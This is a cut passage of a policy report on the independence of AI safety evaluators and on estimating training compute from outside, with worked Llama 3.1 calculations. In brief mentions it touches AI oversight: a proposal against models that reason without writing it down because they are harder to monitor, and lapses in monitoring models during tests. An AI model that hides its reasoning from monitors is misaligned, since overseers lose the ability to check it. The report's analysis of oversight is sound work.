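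In December 2025, four people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the ChatGPT study. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

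Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI told *WIRED* that its economists did rigorous work and that it had expanded the scope of their research. Cunningham's message is good evidence that he saw a conflict between research and advocacy, but weaker evidence that OpenAI rejected sound research because of its conclusions. Identifying a study that the company had blocked would make that allegation easier to assess.

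### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. They worked on safety and alignment rather than economics or policy, but their case shows that employees may risk their jobs by working closely with outside researchers.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. Over the summer, Balesni urged AI companies not to develop models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because such models would be harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from his own proposal before sharing it. Korbak dealt with Greenblatt as OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation.

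On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
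|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and not their safety concerns | A pretext for punishing them for speaking out on safety or working with outsiders |
| Confidential information | They mishandled it, and the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter describes | They never shared it with anyone outside the company |
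| Signal | The company had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a normal security precaution |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason; she had asked it to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Explanation given | The company generally keeps employment matters private | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled |

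Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated and dismissed the researchers, and that it objected to how some of them communicated with an outsider. Nobody has shown publicly that any of them leaked confidential information. Greenblatt denies being the source for *The Information*. In the statement that Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI does not say what information the researchers mishandled or what the further breach of trust was. It may be protecting their privacy or its own secrets, but without those details outsiders have little reason to accept its account over theirs.

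The claim that OpenAI punished them for their views is also unproven. Their work with outsiders and the timing of the dismissals make it plausible, but OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of public criticism from them. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI may also have had several motives, or different ones for each person.

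The dismissals could discourage other employees, whatever the reason for them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, but the fear would be understandable, since employees can't avoid breaking a rule they don't know. In their letter of 8 October, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November.

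OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the latest dismissals. They asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Such a promise could protect disclosures to independent researchers, which California's SB 53 does not protect.

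### Influence inside a company and selective publication

Employees can notice problems that outsiders cannot see. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If the account is accurate, the employees knew about the problem and could reach executives, but lacked the influence to get it fixed.

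Insiders may sometimes have more success. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and Pachocki later called for limits that would depend on progress in monitoring AI. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Balesni influenced Pachocki, but an academic would have had far less opportunity to do so.

Readers of in-house research see only what the company released. Even if each study is accurate, the overall picture may be misleading, such as when a company publishes that people find its chatbot useful but not how often it gives them harmful advice. Findings therefore deserve more trust when publishing them hurts the company. For example, OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its perplexity scores, and it had little obvious reason to overstate how fast it was progressing while calling for limits.

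A company can make selective publication harder by committing to release the same measurements on a fixed schedule, whatever the results. Anthropic plans to publish its automation figures regularly, according to Mint, so outsiders would notice if it stopped. Outsiders would also need to know about changes in method, since a new way of rating tasks could hide a real increase or create an apparent one. A schedule doesn't cover subjects the company never measures, and for those it would have to let outsiders choose some of the questions.

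## How dependence creates conflicts of interest

A developer's employees have a reason not to embarrass the company, because it pays their salaries. An outside evaluator may have similar reasons even if she has never worked there. She has a conflict of interest whenever she stands to gain from one conclusion rather than another, whether or not the possible gain influences her. A contract or a list of shareholdings can prove the conflict exists. Showing that it biased her work would require comparing the work with that of people who had no such tie, or her drafts with what she published.

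### What each tie could change

| Tie to the developer | What it could change | What would count as evidence of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The evaluator softens findings to win the next contract | Evaluators whom the company pays find fewer problems in the same model than others do |
| Free model credits | She avoids disputes with the supplier, or picks projects that suit its models | She criticises suppliers less than other developers for similar faults |
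| Other business with the developer | Her firm protects a larger contract elsewhere in the company | Sales managers comment on drafts, or reports become harsher once the other business ends |
| Shares | She delays or plays down news that would lower the price | Shareholders on a team rate the same evidence as less worrying than their colleagues do |
| Job prospects | She avoids offending people who might hire her | People who later join the developer had written milder reports than colleagues who did not |
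| Shared donors | Her organisation avoids subjects that could hurt a donor's investment | A donor objects to a project and the organisation drops it |
| Fear of losing access | She accepts redactions, gentler wording or a narrower scope | Drafts are more critical than the published version, without new facts to explain the change |

Ending one kind of dependence on a developer may leave others in place. An evaluator who refuses all payment may still rely on free credits, such as the roughly $400,000 worth that the Hugging Face investigators used. Even one who buys her own credits still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

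Fear of losing access is probably a conflict of interest for more evaluators than any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, argues in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies hold all the bargaining power. For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment to fit. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Lack of time makes a report weaker but not necessarily more favorable to the company. SecureBio also published the details, which an evaluator anxious to please OpenAI might not have done.

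### An illustration of the incentive

The prospect of renewed access to a developer's models can affect an evaluator's report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator values future access at 40 units. She believes there is a 90 per cent chance that the company will renew her access if her report is mild, and a 60 per cent chance if it is critical.

- Expected value after a mild report: 0.9 × 40 = 36 units
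- Expected value after a critical report: 0.6 × 40 = 24 units
- Expected loss from being critical: 36 − 24 = 12 units

The evaluator will still publish the critical report if honesty is worth more than 12 units to her, as it may well be. But she could also keep the finding in the report and soften the language. If a softened report left the chance of renewal at 80 per cent, her expected loss would be only 4 units. A conflict of this kind is therefore more likely to affect emphasis and redactions than to make an evaluator hide a result. The company doesn't have to threaten her, because the incentive depends only on what she expects.

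Now suppose she has a contract that guarantees access for three years and bars the company from ending it over what she writes. After a report in the first year, she keeps her access for the rest of the term whether the report was mild or critical. That access is worth 40 units in both cases, so the expected loss from publishing a critical report is zero.

The contract also has to guarantee the quality of the access. If the company could answer the evaluator's questions more slowly after a critical report, reducing the value of her access to 34 units, she would again lose 6. The original problem also returns in the last year if the company decides whether to renew the contract. A non-renewable term would prevent that but waste the evaluator's experience, so it might be better to let a third party decide on renewal.

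### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a collection of very hard original mathematics problems for testing AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying for them.

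Responding to complaints on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said its contract with OpenAI had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a separate held-out set. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material it had.

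The case is good evidence that a funding agreement changed what a research organisation told the public and its own contributors. Any mathematician who would have refused to write problems for OpenAI had no chance to do so, and later disclosure could not undo that. The case is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he personally believed the result but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

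In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10 per cent, lower than OpenAI had claimed. This suggests that OpenAI's funding had not stopped Epoch from publishing a result that made the company's claim look less impressive. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the two tests used different versions of the model and probably different amounts of computing power.

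### METR's credits, donors and personal ties

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other companies have given it model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing a supplier could therefore disrupt work other than evaluating that supplier's models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free use of models and its work with non-public ones "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

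The same disclosure covers personal ties. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close relationships with company employees. METR recently adopted a conflict of interest policy for weighing the skills a project needs against possible bias. Excluding everyone with such ties would be difficult. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

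A developer can have some influence over how an evaluator's findings are written up even when it doesn't pay for the evaluation. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it took no payment and approved the final summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it first, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

METR's funding became more controversial once METR began discussing embedded work at Anthropic, which it planned to pay for itself. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubted that METR could be independent when it had links to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. METR says that it does not accept funding from AI companies or the executives who run them. That policy would rule out direct payment, but not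 donations from people who own shares in an AI company without running it. A list of METR's large donors and their holdings in AI companies would help outsiders judge how serious this is.

To show bias, the critics would need evidence that METR treats Anthropic too gently. METR's published work contains little, since its May review and its autumn study of Anthropic's research both criticised the company's risk reports. But comparing how METR treats different developers is difficult, because it tried not to invite such comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report.

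There is better evidence that METR worried about access. The Hugging Face investigators admitted worrying that companies might stop inviting outsiders at all. That concern is more public-spirited than protecting METR's own access, but it could soften a report just as much. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters in the story The Indian Express carried that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that privileged access "comes at a cost".

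So far METR's criticism has not ended its access. Anthropic gave it the most generous terms of any evaluator five months after the May review, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with it less than three months after the Hugging Face report. OpenAI's agreement was narrower than METR had proposed. The narrower scope could have been a reaction to the report, ordinary caution or the result of bargaining, and the public record doesn't show which.

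### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Accenture has at least two conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation, so a harsh report could put later fees at risk. The two companies also have a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to large businesses, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for a common business use, Accenture's consultants could lose sales, whether or not Anthropic renewed the evaluation contract.

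Anthropic has partly acknowledged the first conflict. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that when the company announced it would pay Accenture, it also argued that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic justified paying directly by saying the work was important and urgent. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, but AFP's account gives no date for replacing it.

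The companies have said less about the second conflict. Anthropic did not reply to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that don't mention the problem. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust them. He could support that by saying whether Accenture's sales staff can see Faculty's drafts and whether anyone at Faculty earns a bonus tied to Claude sales.

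Accenture's size may help, since a large consultancy can survive losing one client more easily than a small non-profit can survive losing access to frontier models. Its agreement is non-exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will evaluate other developers. Working for several developers would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic's fees, but would also give it a reason to seem easy to work with. These facts establish a conflict of interest, but they don't show that Faculty has changed a finding.

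### OpenAI's reported offer for Goodfire

Goodfire, one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, could have become part of OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that the two had talked several times over the summer, as OpenAI tried to understand its security breaches. A senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or forming some other commercial partnership, according to IT之家's Chinese summary of the report, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The proposed price was over four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion.

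Goodfire refused OpenAI's offer, reportedly because its managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. The refusal suggests that Goodfire can say no to OpenAI, but its plan works only if developers keep buying. Goodfire's shareholders would also benefit from a second offer, so they could lose money if the company quarreled publicly with OpenAI.

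Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, so one of OpenAI's main competitors owns part of a company that works inside OpenAI. This could bias Goodfire against OpenAI, though the sum is small for a company of Goodfire's value. These ties would be more worrying if Goodfire were auditing OpenAI, but it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers, who have good reason to want accurate findings. The risk to the public is that OpenAI will cite Goodfire's work as independent assurance, since it announced Goodfire together with three organisations that do assess its safety claims.

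### A trial with pollution auditors

The examples from AI are too few to show how often conflicts of interest change findings. Some of the best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, many of which had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

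They worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. About half, selected at random, stayed with the old system. At the others, the experiment made several changes:

- Auditors no longer competed for clients, because the researchers assigned them to plants at random.
- A central fund paid them a fixed fee.
- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
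- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

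The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can cause them to misreport, because plants were assigned to each system at random. It applies most closely to arrangements like Accenture's, where the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. It applies only in part to METR, which takes no fee but still needs an invitation. Because the trial introduced its changes together, it can't show that assigning auditors at random or paying them centrally would work as well alone.

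The size of the effect probably doesn't transfer to AI evaluation. An engineer can find out whether an auditor lied by measuring emissions from the same chimney again, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model is safe. Repeat checks would also need a second evaluator with the same access. Evaluators of frontier models publish under their own names to a critical audience of other researchers, which may deter crude falsification better than reporting privately to a regulator.

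### Company funding and drug studies

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed it in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by source of funding, though not every paper measured every outcome.

| Outcome | Ratio, company-sponsored to other studies | 95 per cent confidence interval |
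|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Part of the difference could come from what companies choose to compare a drug with, or which results they publish.

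Unlike the Gujarat trial, the review can't prove that sponsorship caused the difference, because companies may fund more trials of drugs that are likely to work. The drug studies also resemble a developer's own safety tests, or tests it commissions, more than unpaid work by an outside organisation. The 27 per cent figure is therefore not a good basis for predicting how Accenture's reports will compare with METR's.

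The third row of the table may be the most useful for AI. An evaluator could report every measurement correctly and still write a reassuring summary that the measurements don't support. Readers with the detailed results can check for this, so redacting the evidence behind a conclusion does more damage when the evaluator has a financial tie to the developer.

### The evaluators' open letter

The open letter that more than 200 researchers eventually signed appeared on the day of the Accenture announcement, with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, among the first signatories. The letter calls for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", and AFP quotes three minimum conditions for the organisations that employ them:

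- Frontier developers should not own or govern them.
- They should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers.
- They should not accept payment or any other reward "contingent on the evaluator's findings".

The letter also asks for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition because of its joint business group with Anthropic, unless "significant" is interpreted very leniently. It may well meet the third. The letter doesn't forbid a developer from paying its evaluator a flat fee or giving it free credits, because neither depends on the findings. In practice, payment can still depend on the findings if the evaluator hopes for another contract. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire raises a similar question of degree, since a small shareholder doesn't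 control a company.

The three conditions would do little about the loss in the illustration, because an evaluator could meet all of them and still expect to lose 12 units for a critical report. The demand for protection from retaliation addresses this loss, but such protection would be hard to enforce because a company can always give another reason for not renewing.

### Comparing the remedies

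| Remedy | Ties it weakens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None directly, but readers can allow for all of them | Readers can't tell how far to discount a finding |
| Pooled funding | Fees | The developer still controls access |
| Random assignment | Fees and fear of losing access, if developers must accept the result | There are few qualified evaluators |
| Bans on other business | Other business with the developer | Some large firms with useful staff could not take part |
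| Fixed access terms | Fear of losing access | The incentive returns before renewal, and personal ties may grow |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it makes the others easier to enforce. AEF-1 already includes questions about conflicts of interest. The FrontierMath case shows that timing matters, so a contract should let an evaluator name its funder before anyone joins the project or relies on the result.

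A pooled fund would collect money from developers and use it to pay evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes contributions of about $10 million to $50 million from companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. This is roughly 0.05 per cent of that spending, and comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Philanthropists could also contribute. The fund would also select the evaluators, which matters as much as the payment, because an evaluator the company selects still has to please it. If contributions were voluntary, though, a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying.

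Random assignment would go further, because no one could pick a friendly evaluator. It is harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and a group that specialises in biology can't replace one that studies monitoring. An authority could still draw at random from three or four groups qualified for a given task. The developer would have to accept whichever group was drawn and give up any right to approve members of its team.

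Bans on other business fit Accenture's case well, but they could leave the work to small non-profits that have fewer staff and depend more on access. A less strict rule could require a separate evaluation unit with its own budget and management. This would reduce pressure from sales staff, though the parent company would still lose money if the unit damaged a client's reputation.

Fixed terms are the most direct way to address the renewal problem, and they don't require anyone to prove why a company ended an agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Continuous verification would need long agreements anyway. But evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions or want to work there. Rotating staff while the organisation keeps its access would reduce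 that risk.

Different evaluators need different remedies. METR would gain more from guaranteed access than from a pooled fund, because it already refuses fees. For Accenture, a pooled fund would address the conflict created by the evaluation fee but not the one created by the joint business group. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Without such a law, a developer can refuse any of these terms and look for an evaluator who will accept less.

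## Estimating training compute from outside

Outsiders can estimate how much computation went into a developer's models even if the developer refuses access to every evaluator, because large training runs need chips, electricity and money on a scale that is hard to hide completely.

Some legal duties depend on training compute, with thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent technical way to verify the figures companies report or to detect unreported training runs. Outside estimates are therefore one of the few checks available.

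Lawmakers chose compute partly because a company can calculate it in advance from its training plans, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers it most useful for initially selecting models that need closer examination, since better data or a better design can make a model more capable without extra compute.

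Estimates also show how many models a threshold would cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. It forecast 103 to 306 above the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the higher one (90 per cent confidence intervals). A regulator may therefore need more staff to examine every model above a fixed threshold.

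### Two ways to calculate it

The first method counts the operations a model needs to learn from its training data. A language model does about 2 operations per parameter (or weight) to process one token, one multiplication and one addition. This step is called the forward pass.

During training, the software then works backwards through the model to find out how to improve each parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this backward pass involves two calculations in each layer. One measures how the error depends on the layer's weights, and the other how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6:

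training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the model goes through the same data twice, those tokens count twice.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the model into groups of parameters called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula should include only the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Using all trillion parameters in the formula would give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times too high and well above the threshold.

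The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations per second a chip can do. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and it is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, though utilisation was about 25 per cent for GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA.

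Epoch, whose FrontierMath test OpenAI funded, prefers the first method when it has the necessary details, because the second usually requires a guess about utilisation. One Epoch analysis of what drives growth in training compute had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, for anyone to try both methods. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, a figure given in *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes on the model. The first method gives:

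6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) also gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. This match is weaker evidence for the outside estimate than an independent measurement would be, because Meta probably calculated its budget in much the same way.

For the second method, the model card in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* lists 30.84 million GPU hours for the 405B model, or about 1.11 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds. (A GPU is the type of chip Meta used, in this case NVIDIA's H100.) The peak speed of an H100 is 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the number format Meta used, according to NVIDIA. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the stage of training, and 41 per cent for its main set-up with 16,384 GPUs. This gives:

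(1.11 × 10¹¹) × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second result is 19 per cent higher than the first, and two things could explain most of the difference. The first formula leaves out part of attention, the process by which a model relates each token to others in the text. That part depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. In an example with training sequences of 8,192 tokens, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations per sequence for this model, while the formula gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶. Using NVIDIA's count would raise the first estimate by 9 per cent, to 4.1 × 10²⁵.

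The second estimate may be too high because GPUs can be reserved for a training run without doing useful work. During one 54-day period, Meta's run stopped 466 times, mostly because of unexpected faults, but Meta reported that useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the time. If the published GPU hours include the lost time, the second estimate falls to between 4.1 and 4.5 × 10²⁵.

| Calculation | Estimate (FLOP) |
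|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, with NVIDIA's count of operations | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU hours at 41 per cent utilisation | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, if a tenth of the hours were unproductive | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

The close agreement between the corrected figures is partly luck. Meta does not say whether its GPU hours include interruptions or the fine-tuning that followed the main run. But every estimate puts the model above the EU threshold and below California's, so the uncertainty does not change the model's status under either law.

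### How Epoch estimates closed models

Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of parameters, training tokens or GPU hours. Epoch maintains a database of notable models and estimates the missing figures from whatever evidence it can find.

Sometimes a company discloses part of the calculation. OpenAI wrote that it had trained ImageGPT, an early model that generated images, for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older NVIDIA chip). Epoch added two reasonable assumptions of its own: that a large company in 2020 would have used a 16-bit number format, for which the chip's peak speed is 125 trillion operations per second, and that the chips ran at 30 per cent of that speed. It estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

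For GPT-4, Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports for a rough idea of the hardware and the length of the run. It uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, which could be up to 31 times too high or too low. A speculative estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would range from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, too wide to establish whether a model had crossed either threshold.

Epoch can also estimate a closed model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. Epoch combines many tests, checks whether the estimate holds when it leaves some results out, and considers what it knows about the developer's resources.

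Estimating compute from test scores works best when the models get similar ability from the same compute. For leading models from 2024, Epoch used only comparison models that were at least about as efficient as Llama 3. If a company finds a much better training method, its model will score higher than others with the same compute, and the curve will overestimate how much compute the model used. Researchers also can't use these estimates to study whether compute improves test scores, because the estimates are based on that relationship. Epoch labels the estimates so that others can exclude them.

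Researchers can also estimate compute from cost. If a company spent $100 million renting H100s at $2 an hour, it bought 50 million GPU hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. At $4 an hour, the same budget would have bought half as much compute. Cost estimates can be imprecise too. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI uses a figure of around $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5, but in a note it expects the model's training cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's, which was around $500 million.

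Statements by company staff help but can be vague. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described GPT-4.5 as "aiming for another 10x jump", in a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*. Even if he meant ten times the compute of GPT-4, he was describing a goal. Multiplying Epoch's GPT-4 estimate by ten would also carry over its uncertainty.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its database trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In an undated summary, Epoch AI puts Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls it the largest known training run. Companies that disclosed too little for an estimate may well have done larger runs.

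Epoch AI does not appear to have published a training compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026. It did test GPT-6 Astra, which took first place on its index of AI capabilities in September, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*. Epoch could measure the model's abilities by using it, but that would not have revealed its training compute.

Researchers can also rarely check the accuracy of estimates for closed models, because a developer would have to publish its compute after Epoch had estimated it, and very few companies publish it at all. The Llama calculation shows that the formulas work when the inputs are known, but it doesn't test how well outsiders guess the inputs.

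### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

Epoch concluded in September 2025 that GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, had "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5. Until then, OpenAI had used more compute for each new generation of GPT models. Epoch gave no figure for either model and acknowledged that the exact numbers were uncertain.

Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason and solve problems. According to Epoch, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then, around September 2024, researchers developed methods that made extra post-training much more worthwhile. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training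 compute.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time, experiments and suitable training data. Epoch thinks OpenAI released a smaller model sooner because of competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch did not have internal records to confirm it.

The ranking could be more reliable than either compute estimate. If Epoch misjudged OpenAI's utilisation by the same proportion for both models, both estimates would be wrong but the ranking would stay the same. The ranking would be less reliable if Epoch underestimated how much post-training GPT-5 received.

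Estimates of training compute based on test scores can also be wrong, as GPT-5 shows. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, so a researcher using a curve fitted to older models would probably have concluded that it had used more compute. A law based only on training compute could lead regulators to make the opposite mistake and treat GPT-5 as the less capable model.

Epoch's finding covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. Epoch had to interpret reports by *The Information* to get these figures. For 2024, the reports listed $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", meaning one year's share of an earlier purchase. Epoch assumed that OpenAI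 was spreading the purchase over two years, so it counted the full $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading it over four years, the purchase was worth $4 billion and the 2024 total was $7 billion, still less than the 2025 projection.

Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Without an estimate for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether it was right.

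### How errors multiply

The hardware formula multiplies several uncertain quantities, so their errors multiply too. In an invented example, a news report suggests that a company trained a model on about 25,000 H100s for 70 days. An analyst thinks the chip count could be wrong by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, the training time by 1.4, and her assumed utilisation of 40 per cent by 1.3.

| | Low | Central | High |
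|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 15,600 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Days | 50 | 70 | 98 |
| Utilisation | 31% | 40% | 52% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

None of the three inputs is very uncertain, but the highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest. The whole range is above the EU threshold, so the analyst can be confident that the model crossed it, but she can't tell whether it also crossed California's.

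It would be unlucky for all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel out, and she can combine them using logarithms:

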